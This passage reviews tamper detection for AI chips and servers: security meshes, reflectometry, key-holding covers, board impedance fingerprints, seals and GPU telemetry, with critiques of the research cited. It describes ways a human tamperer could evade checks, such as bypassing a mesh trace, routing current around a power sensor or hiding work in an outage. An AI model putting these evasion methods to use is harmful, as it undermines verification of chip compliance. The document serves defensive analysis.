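
### Meshes, from resistance to echoes

A mesh protects the wall of an enclosure rather than the space inside it. It is often a flexible circuit board with a long, winding copper trace. The manufacturer builds the board into the case or wraps it around a component. According to the Max Planck Society's *An alarm system against hardware attacks*, such a mesh can protect a processor or a memory module but cannot wrap around an entire computer case.

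The simplest circuit measures the resistance of the trace, which rises sharply if a drill cuts it. Thales' *Mesh Sensor*, a commercial circuit design, does this at up to 16 points, each with a low and a high alarm threshold. Thales gives a detection time of less than 100 microseconds, whereas Anti-Tamper Radio needs 2.5 seconds to average ten sweeps. The difference matters a great deal if the enclosure has to erase a key before the tamperer can read it, but hardly at all if an inspector will look at the record a month later.

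A careful tamperer can avoid breaking the circuit by exposing two points on the trace, soldering a wire between them, and drilling through the stretch that the wire bypasses. If the mesh contains 10 m of trace and the wire bypasses 5 cm, the resistance falls by 0.5%. But copper's resistance changes by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, so cooling the mesh by little more than one degree has the same effect. If the enclosure's temperature varies by 20 °C, the monitoring circuit must either correct for temperature or tolerate changes of about 8%, which is enough to hide a bypass of 80 cm.

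Circuits can also measure capacitance, the amount of charge that neighbouring traces store at a given voltage. It can change when a tool comes close, even if nothing breaks, but it too is a single total for a long trace. *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026), an article on the electronics news site Hackaday, explains that circuits based on resistance or capacitance have trouble combining high sensitivity with few errors. Vasile, Codreanu and colleagues write in *Active tamper detection circuit based on the analysis of pulse response* (2017) that passive circuits use little power but can't detect small changes in a mesh, whereas an active circuit can send a pulse through the mesh and analyse the response.

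The spacing of the traces also limits what a mesh can detect, since a drill narrower than the gap between two traces may pass without touching either. There is little public information about how manufacturers build their meshes. In *Tamper-Sensing Meshes in the Wild*, the hardware researcher jaseg presented a survey of about 30 devices, most of which had mesh features of half a millimetre or larger.

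Time-domain reflectometry can show where on the trace something has changed. The circuit sends a sharp pulse into the mesh, and part of the pulse returns as an echo from every place where the electrical properties of the trace change, such as a bend, a joint or a probe. The delay of the echo gives the distance:

distance = v·t / 2

Here t is the delay and v is the speed of the pulse, about 15 cm per nanosecond on an ordinary circuit board. The formula divides by two because the pulse travels out and back. A circuit that can separate echoes 200 picoseconds apart can distinguish changes 1.5 cm apart. The 5 cm bypass that barely altered the resistance would make every echo from beyond it arrive up to 0.7 nanoseconds early, more than three times the 200 picoseconds the circuit can resolve.

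A steep pulse also produces stronger echoes from small disturbances. A probe touching the trace adds a small capacitance, C. The height of its echo, as a fraction of the pulse, is approximately

C·Z / (2T)

where Z is the impedance of the trace (its resistance to a fast-changing signal) and T is the time the pulse takes to rise. With a 1-picofarad probe on a 50-ohm trace, a pulse that rises in 200 picoseconds returns an echo of about 12.5%. If the pulse takes 5 nanoseconds to rise, the echo is only 0.5%, which noise can easily hide.

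In *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry*, Götte and Scheuermann (2026) achieved a rise time and a time resolution better than 200 picoseconds with components costing less than €10. They describe this as 25 times better than previous work. Laboratory instruments are faster but far too expensive to build into every device. According to Hackaday, a microcontroller generates the pulse and times the echoes, and an amplifier chip designed for HDMI video cables sharpens the pulse. The mesh is also cheap because it can be an ordinary printed circuit board instead of a specially manufactured foil.

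Götte and Scheuermann designed test boards with four meshes each and measured about 120 specimens. The attacks included touching a trace with an oscilloscope probe and soldering fine wires to it. A simple classifier compared the echoes with the fingerprint of the untouched mesh and missed none of the attacks.

Even if the researchers had attacked each of the 120 or so specimens once, detecting every attack would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5%. A perfect detection rate also doesn't show how often the classifier would raise a false alarm in service.

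Hackaday reports that the circuit is sensitive enough to detect slight differences between copies of the same mesh, so a tamperer can't simply replace the mesh with a new one of the same design. The circuit also reportedly detects temperature changes, which could cause false alarms in a server that heats up and cools down with its workload. It erases data only after enough successive measurements show a significant change, but an hour of extra heat could meet that condition. A classifier would need baseline measurements across the full range of working temperatures.

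According to Hackaday, an attacker could bypass the system, but only with great skill and custom equipment such as a non-conductive drill bit.

### Covers that hold a key

A mesh that raises an alarm needs power at all times, but an envelope based on a physically unclonable function (PUF) needs no battery because the device derives the key to its data from measurements of the envelope. Staat and colleagues cite a circuit-board cover in which these measurements are capacitances within a mesh.

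The derived key has to be identical every time, but the capacitances vary slightly with heat and age. Designers therefore add error correction, which can also undo some of the changes caused by tampering. Suppose a cover provides 128 values and the software can correct up to 10 that have changed. A hole that alters 8 of them leaves the key intact if heat and age alter no more than 2 others. Correcting fewer values would make small holes easier to detect, but heat and age could then occasionally lock out an honest owner.

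In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) examined how PUF-based envelopes and other enclosures might protect AI chips. Their proposal, flexHEG, places a small processor next to each AI chip to check compliance with agreed rules, and surrounds both with a secure enclosure. They note that deriving a key from an envelope might take seconds, which is too long to stop some attacks on a running chip, so they suggest combining the envelope with active sensors that respond within milliseconds.

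Also, losing the key disables a chip only if the chip can't run without the data that the key decrypts. That data could be the chip's firmware, but a state that obtained one readable copy of the firmware, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could run every chip it had broken open. Petrie and Aarne also point out that the key passes through wires and memory cells when the device uses it, and a tamperer with laboratory equipment might read it there. They propose arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those parts without first destroying the PUF.

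### Fitting an enclosure to an AI server

The security modules that already use these techniques are small and run cool compared with AI chips, so their enclosures don't have to release as much heat. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the main American certification standard for such modules. They know of no public attack that has defeated any of the four, although researchers have broken an older IBM model. It is uncertain how well these enclosures would withstand an attack by a state.

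NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. One option is to put the protective layer between the chip and its cooling plate, where all the heat has to pass through it. The temperature difference across the layer is

ΔT = P·L / (k·A)

where P is the power, L the thickness of the layer, k its thermal conductivity and A its area. Take a chip with a surface of 16 cm² and a mesh on plastic film 0.1 mm thick, with a typical conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree. The film would add 375 °C, and even a film a tenth as thick would add almost 40 °C. A ceramic such as aluminium nitride conducts heat hundreds of times better and would add less than one degree, so a mesh might work there if engineers could build it on ceramic. Petrie and Aarne accordingly require the layer to be very thin and very thermally conductive.

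The alternative is to enclose the chip together with its cooling plate and let the heat out through the wall. With air cooling, air has to flow through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing it through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, and using radio to check that nobody has changed the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, which dense racks such as NVIDIA's NVL72 require, pipes could pass through the wall. The coolant could also stay in a closed loop inside the enclosure and transfer its heat to a second liquid at the wall, so that no open pipe leads to the chip.

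Liquid cooling would affect the radio method, but Staat and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how. Servers with fewer fans should disturb the signal less. But water absorbs radio waves, and metal cooling plates and pipes would shield parts of the case from the antennas. The response may also change as the coolant warms up or as air bubbles pass through it. Petrie and Aarne also caution that tests of the radio prototype they cite used only metallic probes.

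The enclosure also has to allow for repairs, which become more frequent the more chips it holds. If 5% of AI chips failed each year, an enclosure around a single chip would need opening once in 20 years on average. With 8 chips inside, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 34%, and with the 72 chips of an NVL72 rack it is 97%. Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to open an enclosure after closing it, and suggest including spare chips so that the rest can keep working after a few failures. This is fairly simple in the NVL72, where the chips communicate through central switches. It is harder in grids such as those that link Google's AI chips, because the network has to route data around the failed chip.

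Staat and colleagues point out that the owner of a radio-monitored case can open it for repairs, close it and record a new baseline, whereas a security mesh can't be opened and resealed. The verifier still needs a trusted person or camera to watch the repair.

Despite the repairs, a larger enclosure has advantages. It doesn't need to fit closely around a particular chip model, so engineers could design and deploy it sooner, especially if it matched the standard dimensions of a server tray or rack. Petrie and Aarne consider treating an entire data centre as the enclosure. But a large enclosure has more surface where a tamperer might find a weak spot, and getting through it gives access to every chip inside. A chip-scale enclosure has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The manufacturer can add it early in the supply chain, and altering the protected circuits would probably take advanced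 laboratory tools, but chip companies would need to cooperate and the changes might take years. Petrie and Aarne recommend using both, so that the outer enclosure makes it hard to get laboratory tools near the inner one.

Cost also limits the choice. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that AI developers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% typically, 5% to comply with regulations, and 20% if political leaders strongly supported the scheme. An antenna system based on $5 radio chips, or a reflectometer with €10 of components, would cost a negligible amount compared with an AI server. The expense is more likely to come from redesigned cooling, spare chips, and interruptions caused by false alarms.

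The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures a chip's power use and doesn't test whether an enclosure is intact. They list a tamper-evident enclosure as a separate future project. A useful first experiment would repeat the ten-day server test in a liquid-cooled tray of AI chips, with the antennas and monitor inside, and include plastic probes, attacks from below, and repairs by technicians.

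## Comparing circuit boards, chips and seals with their earlier records

An enclosure monitor can reveal that someone got in but not what they changed, and some monitoring devices may sit on boards without an enclosure. In either case, an inspector can measure or photograph the hardware and have software compare the result with a trusted record. The record may describe the same device at an earlier date, another device of the same model, or the design the manufacturer was supposed to build. None of the experiments in this section used an AI chip. The closest test used a reconfigurable chip that shares its package with stacked memory, as AI chips do.

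### Measuring a board's power network

Every part that needs electricity connects to the board's power delivery network. This consists of voltage regulators, the copper that carries the current, capacitors that smooth it, and the wiring inside the chips. The network's impedance, or opposition to alternating current, depends on the frequency of the current. Each part has some capacitance, C, and some inductance, L, and tends to affect the impedance most around its resonant frequency:

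f = 1 / (2π√(L·C))

Adding a part to a circuit board changes the board's plot of impedance against frequency. Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *PDNPulse* with an ATtiny85, a cheap microcontroller that a tamperer could hide on a board. They modelled it with a capacitance of 0.9 nanofarads and an inductance of 21 nanohenries, which gives a resonant frequency of about 37 MHz. When they connected one to a test board, the impedance dipped at about 30 MHz. Removing a part or replacing it with a different model also changes the plot.

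A vector network analyser sends a weak signal into the board and records how much of it comes back or reaches another point. Zhu and colleagues took measurements at 1,024 frequencies from 300 kHz to 3 GHz with the board switched off. The parts on the board largely determine the impedance at lower frequencies. At higher frequencies, resonance between the board's copper layers matters more, so a change in the layout or material can also affect the impedance.

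A measurement at one point mainly covers the nearby parts, because capacitors act as barriers between regions of the network. Measuring how a signal travels between two points covers the parts between them, but with more noise. Five points give five single-point measurements and ten measurements between pairs, or 15 curves for each board.

The software can't simply subtract one curve from another. A tiny difference in a capacitor moves a dip sideways, which produces a large difference at that frequency even though the curves have the same shape. Zhu and colleagues used the Fréchet distance, which allows for such shifts:

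F(A, B) = min over α, β of [ max over t of d(A(α(t)), B(β(t))) ]

Here A and B are the curves, d is the straight-line distance between two points, and α and β describe movement along A and B from left to right as t goes from 0 to 1. If two people joined by a rope walk along the curves, one on each, and each may pause but not turn back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest rope that lets both reach the end.

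Zhu and colleagues combined the distances for all the curves into one score for each pair of boards. They suggested a threshold three standard deviations above the average score for pairs of untouched boards.

### What the experiments detected

They tried the method on seven kinds of board. The first was a simple board of their own, of which they made four, with hidden parts that they could switch on and off. The method detected all three hidden parts without a false alarm. The other six were commercial designs:

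| Board | Untouched | Altered or substitute | Difference | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arduino Due (hobbyist computer) | 5 | 5 | Hidden chips | None |
| PYNQ-Z1 (development board) | 3 | 2 | Recycled main chip | None |
| PYNQ-Z2 (development board) | 3 | 2 | Recycled main chip | Some |
| MSI H310M (PC motherboard) | 4 | 3 | One transistor | None |
| Intel I350-T4 (network adapter) | 3 | 3 | Imitation board | None |
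| Arduino Uno (hobbyist computer) | 13 | 26 | Other manufacturers | None |

"None" means only that some threshold completely separated the two groups in these measurements. The samples are also small. If five untouched boards produce no false alarms, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 45%. With thirteen boards, it could be as high as 21%. Comparing every board with every other produces more scores, but they all come from the same few boards.

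The PYNQ-Z2 result shows that ordinary variation between boards can exceed the effect of tampering. Two of the three untouched boards had main chips made in the 33rd week of 2020, and the third had one from the 21st week. The third board differed more from the other two than one of those two did from a board with a recycled chip, so no single threshold could separate untouched boards from tampered ones.

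Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to keep records of several batches and give a new board the label of the records it most resembles. On the Arduino Uno boards, this classifier reliably reached 100% accuracy with three measuring points and four training boards from each group. However, it was trained on labelled boards that included the substitutes.

Accuracy also depended on the number of measuring points. On the Arduino Due, it ranged from 62% to 91% with one point, depending on which point was used, and was 100% with any four. A tamperer can exploit gaps in coverage by placing a chip next to large capacitors, which mask its effect. In a simulation of this, measurements at a single point were at most 52% accurate, barely better than guessing, unless the point was right beside the hidden chip. Measurements between points on either side of the chip were more accurate, but accuracy fell when the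 points were further apart or there were more capacitors.

This is discouraging for AI hardware, which needs many capacitors. A chip that draws 700 watts at 0.8 volts takes 875 amps. If the current suddenly changes by half that amount, the supply's impedance must be below about 0.1 milliohms to keep the voltage within 5%. Zhu and colleagues' test board had an impedance of 0.2 ohms at low frequencies, about 2,000 times as much. A hidden chip on the AI chip's main supply would be much harder to detect, although the AI board's smaller supplies, which power its auxiliary chips, should be more like those in the experiments.

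A cable that bypasses a power sensor may be even harder to detect. Many current sensors measure the voltage across a resistor of about 1 milliohm. A 9-milliohm cable connected in parallel would carry a tenth of the current and lower the resistance by 0.1 milliohms. Zhu and colleagues estimated that they could detect an added resistance of 20 milliohms on their test board, which is a change 200 times larger. The cable might still alter the curve at high frequencies, but it would be simpler to find the cable in a photograph.

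### Photographs and X-rays

*FPIC* (2022), which introduces a collection of labelled circuit-board images, describes the usual way to compare photographs. Software aligns the new image with one of a trusted board, extracts features such as the outlines and markings of parts, and looks for differences. The alignment has to be precise, because an error of two pixels would make the edges of every part look like changes. If a board 50 cm wide spans 5,000 pixels, two pixels cover 0.2 mm, a fifth of the length of a 1 mm resistor.

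Lighting is easier to correct if it changes evenly. The software can compare each small area of the two images by their correlation:

r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(b − b̄)²)

where a and b are the brightness of matching pixels and ā and b̄ are the averages. If every pixel in the new image is 20% brighter, r is still 1. A shadow across part of the area or glare from a solder joint lowers it, as a new part would. Dust does too, but an inspector can clean the board and take another photograph, and a scratch or new solder joint will still be there.

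Small error rates add up because a board has so many parts. If the software wrongly flags 0.1% of parts, it will flag an average of five on an untouched board with 5,000 parts. Fewer than 1% of such boards would pass without a flag.

Some real differences are not signs of tampering. The MSI motherboards came from two legitimate production lines, for which the manufacturer had used different transistors with different markings. Zhu and colleagues treated one line as counterfeit for their experiment. To recognise such substitutions, the verifier needs the manufacturer's list of approved parts for each production run. A tamperer can get around this check by putting an approved part's markings on a different chip.

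Photographs and electrical measurements can compensate for each other's weaknesses. Two batches of Arduino Uno boards from one manufacturer looked identical but had clearly different impedance curves. The imitation Intel adapters, however, had a visible flaw, because a brand name that should have been embossed on one component was not.

Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor's *SoK*, a 2025 USENIX Security conference review of circuit-board attacks, lists features that X-rays can reveal and a camera can't, including the connections between parts, the insides of components, and parts hidden between the layers of a board. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) also calls X-ray imaging a powerful tool for finding security problems in boards.

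Cameras and X-rays both work less well when a cooling plate covers the chip. The plate hides the chip from a camera, and a centimetre of copper lets through less than 2% of 100-kiloelectronvolt X-rays. A hidden silicon chip 0.3 mm thick would absorb only about 1% of the X-rays that remain, as much as a single copper layer in the board. Its metal connections would be easier to see than the silicon. An inspector may therefore have to remove the cooling plate, which takes the server out of service and gives a dishonest technician a chance to tamper with it.

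### What the circuit design should protect

Harrison and colleagues argue that much research on tamper detection addresses attacks that better circuit design would prevent. They reviewed more than fifty attacks and found that most exploited missing or badly implemented cryptographic protection.

In 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that spies had put tiny chips on server motherboards, an attack that researchers often cite. The companies involved denied it, and the article gave too little detail to reconstruct the attack. But the security researcher Trammell Hudson showed how such a chip could work. He proposed replacing a resistor on the line between a server's management controller and its memory with a component that alters the firmware as the controller reads it.

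A chip that looks like a resistor and sits where a resistor belongs is hard to find by inspection. But a controller that checks a cryptographic signature on its firmware before running it will reject firmware that the chip has altered, however well the chip is hidden. Similarly, encrypting and authenticating the messages between an AI chip and a monitoring device can prevent a chip inserted between them from reading the messages or changing them unnoticed.

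Good design can make it harder to break a device's security by adding chips to its board. People repeatedly did this to the first two generations of Microsoft's Xbox. Microsoft designed the Xbox One to treat every signal from outside the main chip as suspect, and Harrison and colleagues know of no successful attack of this kind on it.

For attestation, many computers use a separate security chip to record which software started up, on the assumption that this chip and the processor always reset together. An attacker with access to the board can disconnect the shared reset line, reset only the security chip, and give it false records to sign. Harrison and colleagues recommend that the security chip authenticate the processor that sends the records.

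Cryptography can't protect analogue signals or simple switches, because the parts involved can't run a cryptographic protocol. This is a serious gap for AI monitoring, which may depend on current and temperature sensors. Cryptography also can't stop someone from physically destroying a device. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend starting with secure design and using electrical or optical inspection for the threats that design doesn't address.

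Inspection also finds only changes that are still there. Someone who attaches a probe, copies a key and removes the probe may leave a board that passes. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who undo their changes. An operator has the hardware between inspections, so guarding against key theft calls for secure chip design or sensors that run continuously.

It is also hard to say which inspection method is best. Harrison and colleagues found few physical measurements of how much a realistic attack disturbs a board, and no comprehensive study of how much measurements vary with manufacturing and the environment. Researchers usually test each method on attacks of their own choosing, so perfect scores for different methods aren't comparable.

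### Seals with random patterns

An inspector has to check thousands of features on a circuit board, but a seal can reduce this to checking whether one pattern has changed. The pattern should be random and hard to copy, like the fingerprint of a physical unclonable function (PUF).

IAEA inspectors have long used metal seals, small two-part caps that close over the ends of a wire. Before a seal goes into service, staff record random marks inside the cap. When an inspector later removes the seal, they compare the marks with the record. Another type uses a bundle of optical fibres instead of a wire. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, and light shining through the rest forms a pattern of dots. An inspector can photograph the pattern at each visit without removing the seal.

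Smaller patterns are harder to copy but need better instruments to read. *Optical nano artifact metrics using silicon random nanostructures* (2016) describes patterns that form when rinsing makes microscopic pillars collapse at random during manufacturing. The system measures the surface height and calculates its correlation with a stored template, using the formula above. To simulate an attack, the researchers measured genuine patterns and made five kinds of copy. The copies had noticeably different height statistics, so the system could screen them out before comparing the patterns.

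As with circuit boards, software has to align the images before comparing them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity and Unclonability of Optical Physical Unclonable Functions* (2022) reports experiments in which a laser shone through a membrane with randomly placed holes and produced a speckled image. The researchers aligned the images because their comparison method was very sensitive to small changes.

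### A neural network that reads gold particles

Years of heating, cooling and rubbing can wear away the pattern of a seal on a chip. Alignment alone can't correct for this, so the software has to distinguish wear from tampering. In *Authentication through residual attention-based processing of tampered optical responses*, Wilson, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network called RAPTOR to do this.

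One type of tag consists of gold particles scattered at random over a surface. Under a microscope with dark-field lighting, the particles appear as bright spots on a black background. Software finds the 56 largest spots, measures their radii and calculates the 1,540 distances between pairs of spots. Rotating or shifting the tag under the microscope doesn't change these distances.

RAPTOR first uses the radii to estimate which spot in the new image corresponds to each spot in the old one. It then compares the distances between matched spots and estimates whether the differences are due to wear or tampering.

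The researchers simulated both wear and tampering. For wear, they moved each particle at random, typically by 5% of the image's width. For tampering, they moved the particles by 3.5% to 10%, cut the surface along a random line, pushed the two sides apart, and filled the gap with new particles at the original density. Because the simulated tampering sometimes moved the particles less than wear did, it couldn't be detected from the amount of movement alone.

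The researchers compared RAPTOR with three standard formulas. The Hausdorff distance measures the gap between each particle in the old pattern and the nearest particle in the new one, then takes the largest gap, so one badly displaced particle determines the score. The average Hausdorff distance is the mean of these gaps. The Procrustes distance rotates, shifts and rescales one pattern to fit the other as closely as possible, then adds up the squared gaps that remain.

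| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 97.6% |
| Average Hausdorff distance | 91.2% |
| Procrustes distance | 58.2% |
| Hausdorff distance | 54.9% |

The paper's text gives RAPTOR's lead over the last two as 37.3 and 40.6 percentage points, but these accuracies imply 39.4 and 42.7. The difference doesn't affect the ranking. It matters more that the tampering was only simulated, and that the researchers reported each method's highest validation accuracy, which tends to overstate performance. They also gave no separate false alarm rate. If the 2.4% error rate were the same for worn and tampered tags, inspecting 100,000 untampered tags would produce 2,400 false alarms.

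An ordinary data-centre GPU can make 1,000 comparisons in 80 milliseconds. An inspection would take much longer, because someone has to place each tag under a microscope.

It is also unclear how well the tags would survive on a working chip. The paper describes drying a drop of liquid containing gold particles on clean silicon, whereas Dumé (2024), in *AI-assisted photonic detector identifies fake semiconductor chips*, reports that the team embedded the particles in chip packaging. Dumé adds that the team planned to improve the embedding process and quickly turn the method into an industrial product. For AI hardware, the next test should use real tags that have gone through months of heating and cooling. A tag would also have to span the joint it protects. If it sat entirely on the lid of a package, someone could lift the lid without disturbing the pattern.

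### Where the trusted record comes from

A verifier can photograph a seal on the day of installation and use the photograph as a reference. The same approach works for a circuit board and avoids the problem of variation between boards. Zhu and colleagues unsoldered and resoldered the main chips of their PYNQ-Z1 boards. Each board's distance from its own earlier record was between 2.7 and 11.4, while the threshold for comparing different boards was about 100. A verifier with a record of each board could therefore use a much lower threshold.

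Zhu and colleagues presented this as evidence that harmless repairs wouldn't cause false alarms. But it also means that an operator could remove a monitoring chip, work on it in a laboratory and solder it back without being detected, because the board would pass with a threshold of 100.

An earlier record of the same board can't reveal tampering that happened before the record was made, such as at the factory, because the alteration is already part of the baseline. To find it, the verifier needs an independent reference. Zhu and colleagues suggest getting boards directly from the original manufacturer or taking one apart to confirm that it matches the design. Getting boards from the manufacturer doesn't help if the manufacturer is the suspect. Taking a board apart usually destroys it and verifies only that board, so the verifier should choose it at random after delivery.

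A verifier with no trusted board could compare the boards in a fleet with one another. A few altered boards would stand out if the others were alike. But if someone had compromised the whole production run, as Ansari fears a state might, every board would match.

The remaining option is to calculate the reference from the design. In *Parasitic Circus*, Safa, Schaumont and Tajik (2024) simulated the electrical response of a board from its design files and compared it with measurements of the real board. They designed the 242-component board themselves and simulated tampering by adding capacitors to it in stages.

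Even with no components on the board, the measured curve was 17.2 MHz away from the simulated one. The researchers attributed this shift to impurities in the board material. To allow for such shifts, they compared the curves using dynamic time warping. Like the Fréchet distance, this method stretches the curves to match each other, but it adds up the gaps along the whole curve instead of taking the largest.

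The results for three of the designs show both the promise of the method and its weakness. Lower numbers mean a closer match:

| Real board | Simulated with 3 capacitors | Simulated with 5 | Simulated with 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 capacitors | 33 | 1,316 | 1,270 |
| 3 capacitors | 30 | 1,329 | 1,286 |
| 5 capacitors | 1,227 | 21.3 | 715 |
| 7 capacitors | 1,235 | 60.2 | 170 |

Most mismatches are obvious, but the board with seven capacitors matched the five-capacitor design better than its own. A threshold of 200 would accept the correct seven-capacitor board, but it would also accept a board with two extra capacitors added to the five-capacitor design. When the design had three capacitors, the correct board scored 30 and a board with one missing scored 33. The missing capacitor belonged to a neighbouring power network, which made the test hard, but a verifier without a genuine board couldn't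 know to set the threshold between 30 and 33.

The simulation also depends on small electrical properties of each component that manufacturers may not know exactly. Safa and colleagues had no counterfeit parts to put on the board, so they simulated them by changing these properties. They left much larger boards, with hundreds of components, for future work. An AI server board would be even harder, and its manufacturer would have to share the design files with the verifier.

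### Changes inside the chip package

A tamperer may alter the chip and leave the board alone. Zhu and colleagues' method isn't designed to detect this. *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023) argues that a change to the silicon should also affect the impedance of the power network. The effect is greatest at high frequencies, where the board's capacitors have little influence. It is small, so measuring from inside the package helps.

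Modern AI chips often consist of several pieces of silicon, called chiplets, on a shared base called an interposer. *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) uses one chiplet to check its neighbours. Circuits on that chiplet switch on and off at chosen frequencies, making the shared supply voltage fluctuate. Sensors on the same chiplet measure the fluctuation, which depends on the impedance of everything connected to the supply. The method needs no cooperation from the other chiplets and can detect a malicious circuit even when it is inactive.

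The researchers tested this on an AMD chip with three reconfigurable chiplets and stacked memory. They used a t-test, which divides the difference between two sets of recordings by the uncertainty in that difference, and treated a result above 4.5 as a sign of tampering. The method detected a malicious circuit in a neighbouring chiplet that leaks an encryption key. It also detected an increase from 129 to 133 in the connections in use between two chiplets, which simulated tampering with the interposer. When they compared the untampered encryption circuit with itself, the result stayed below 4.5.

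With 500 recordings in each set, a difference of only 0.28 standard deviations is enough to exceed 4.5. The test is so sensitive that a slight change in temperature or supply voltage between the two sets could have the same effect. The experiments also compared different configurations programmed into a chip, so they don't show how much two genuine chips differ. Monfared and colleagues' method still requires a trusted recording made after manufacturing, so it would miss any malicious circuit already present when that recording was made.

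The verifier can prevent replay by choosing a new combination of switching circuits, sensors and frequencies for each check, as with the mirrors in the warhead store.

*Securing Custom Computing Devices* (Graf, 2025) describes commercial software from Graf's company, Graf Research, that uses a related idea to find counterfeit chips. The software temporarily programs sensors into a reconfigurable chip and uses machine learning to classify the chip as genuine or counterfeit. It needs no external equipment and focuses on repackaged old or inferior chips. The presentation gives no error rates.

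Both methods require programming new circuits into the chip. A GPU doesn't allow this, so its manufacturer would have to build the sensors in, and the verifier would have to trust that the manufacturer had done so honestly.

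## Signs of tampering in the data that chips report

An AI chip's telemetry covers the weeks between inspections, when no inspector can see the circuit board. It costs almost nothing to collect, because the chip already has sensors that protect it from damage and counters that help engineers tune their software. However, the telemetry usually reaches the verifier through software on the operator's server, which makes it less trustworthy.

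### A server that restarts with altered hardware

Suppose a technician shuts down a server for an hour and opens it. He replaces one GPU, fits a cable that carries a tenth of the current around another GPU's power sensor, and starts the server again. Several signals might change, but each could also change after honest maintenance:

| Signal | Possible effect of the tampering | Innocent cause of the same effect |
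|---|---|---|
| Reports | None for an hour | Power cut, network fault or repair |
| Device list | A new serial number | Replacement of a failed GPU |
| Firmware and settings | A different version or option | Routine update |
| Power draw | Lower for the same work | More efficient software |
| Temperature | Too high for the reported power | Dust, or a warmer room |
| Voltage | Slightly different under load | New power supply |
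| Performance counters | A known task runs at a new speed | New driver |
| Error log | New memory or connection errors | A badly seated card |
| Network delay | Longer or shorter | New cable route |

Combinations of readings are more informative. The bypass cable lowers the reported power but not the heat, so the GPU will seem too hot for its reported power. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (Benda, Kurshan and Franzon, 2026) gives readings that allow a rough estimate of this effect for NVIDIA's L40S, a data-centre GPU rated at 350 watts. The GPU drew 44.6 watts at 29.8 °C when idle and 348.9 watts at 66.0 °C under full load, so each extra watt added about 0.12 °C. With the cable in place, the sensor would report 314 watts under full load. A GPU without the cable should settle at about 62 °C at that power, but this one would still be at 66 °C.

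Harmless differences can exceed those 4 °C. In another of their recordings, an L40S drew 237 watts but reached 65 °C, about 12 °C more than the same calculation predicts, although nobody had interfered with its sensors. It was already at 39 °C at the start, so it may have been warm from an earlier job or in a warmer place. A verifier would need a separate baseline for each GPU, as well as the temperature of the air or coolant entering the server.

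Voltage would help less in detecting tampering. The loaded GPU draws about 29 amps at 12 volts. With the same 1-milliohm sensor and 9-milliohm cable as in the circuit-board example, the voltage at the GPU would change by about 3 millivolts, or 0.02%.

Tampering could also be disguised as a repair, because repairs are common. If 5% of GPUs fail each year, a fleet of 100,000 needs about 14 replacements a day. The device list will show each replacement but not the reason for it. The verifier could compare the list with the manufacturer's records, which should show that the manufacturer shipped a GPU with the new serial number and received the failed one.

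### When reports stop

Someone who can alter a temperature reading may still be unable to hide that the server was off, but the operator could have another machine send fake reports during that time. To prevent this, the verifier can issue a new random challenge for each report and require the report to include a signed answer, which the GPU can't produce without power.

An occasional missing report is weak evidence of tampering. If every device randomly missed 0.1% of its hourly reports, about 100 devices in a fleet of 100,000 would miss a report each hour. Three missing reports in a row from the same device would be much more suspicious, because that would happen by chance less than once a year across the whole fleet.

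But real failures aren't independent. A broken network switch can stop a whole rack from reporting for hours, and an operator could deliberately cause such a fault and open one server during the outage. The verifier should therefore compare each device before and after an outage, and compare the length of the outage with the work the operator says it did. If a one-hour repair keeps a server offline for six hours, the operator should explain why.

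The only evidence that a chip has been smuggled may be that its reports are missing. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 article for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A missing report can't show where a chip has gone, and the owner may have retired it, but an inspector can use missing reports to decide which chips to ask for.

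### What the edge AI experiment measured

Benda and colleagues proposed a separate security controller that would read an AI chip's sensors and activity counters directly and look for unusual patterns, so that the data would not pass through the operator's software on its way to the verifier. The controller would be either stacked on top of the chip or built into the silicon base beneath it. They designed it for edge AI, which runs outside data centres in devices such as cameras, vehicles and robots.

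The researchers used NVIDIA's ordinary monitoring software to collect 20 kinds of reading, ten times a second, from L40S GPUs in a university cluster. They did not test the controller itself. They recorded three normal conditions and three that stood in for attacks: an imitation of cryptocurrency mining, repeated copying of data out of the GPU's memory (as if to steal a model), and Rowhammer, which accesses rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows may flip.

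| Condition | Power (watts) | Reported utilisation | Clock speed (MHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 45 | 0% | 0–1,755 |
| Training | 349 | 99.7% | 1,478 |
| Inference (using a trained model) | Under 90 | 0% | 2,520 |
| Imitation mining | 87 | 0% | 2,422 |
| Data copying | 34 | 0% | 210 |
| Rowhammer | 237 | 100% | 2,520 |

When Benda and colleagues plotted several readings together, the six conditions formed separate clusters, but they reported no detection rate or false alarm rate. All three attacks were programs, and none involved opening a server, bypassing a sensor or replacing a part. The recordings were only five minutes long, so thousands of readings from one condition may reflect the circumstances of a single run.

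Two of the attack patterns look doubtful. The imitation mining program used the same matrix multiplication as the training program, yet the GPU reported 0% utilisation for mining and 99.7% for training. Benda and colleagues attribute this to mining software evading the utilisation counter, but they ran no mining software. In the copying test, the GPU reported sending 603 kilobytes a second. At that rate, a single one-gigabyte copy would take almost 28 minutes, but the program was supposed to make such copies repeatedly within five minutes. Either the counter missed nearly all the traffic or the program did very little copying.

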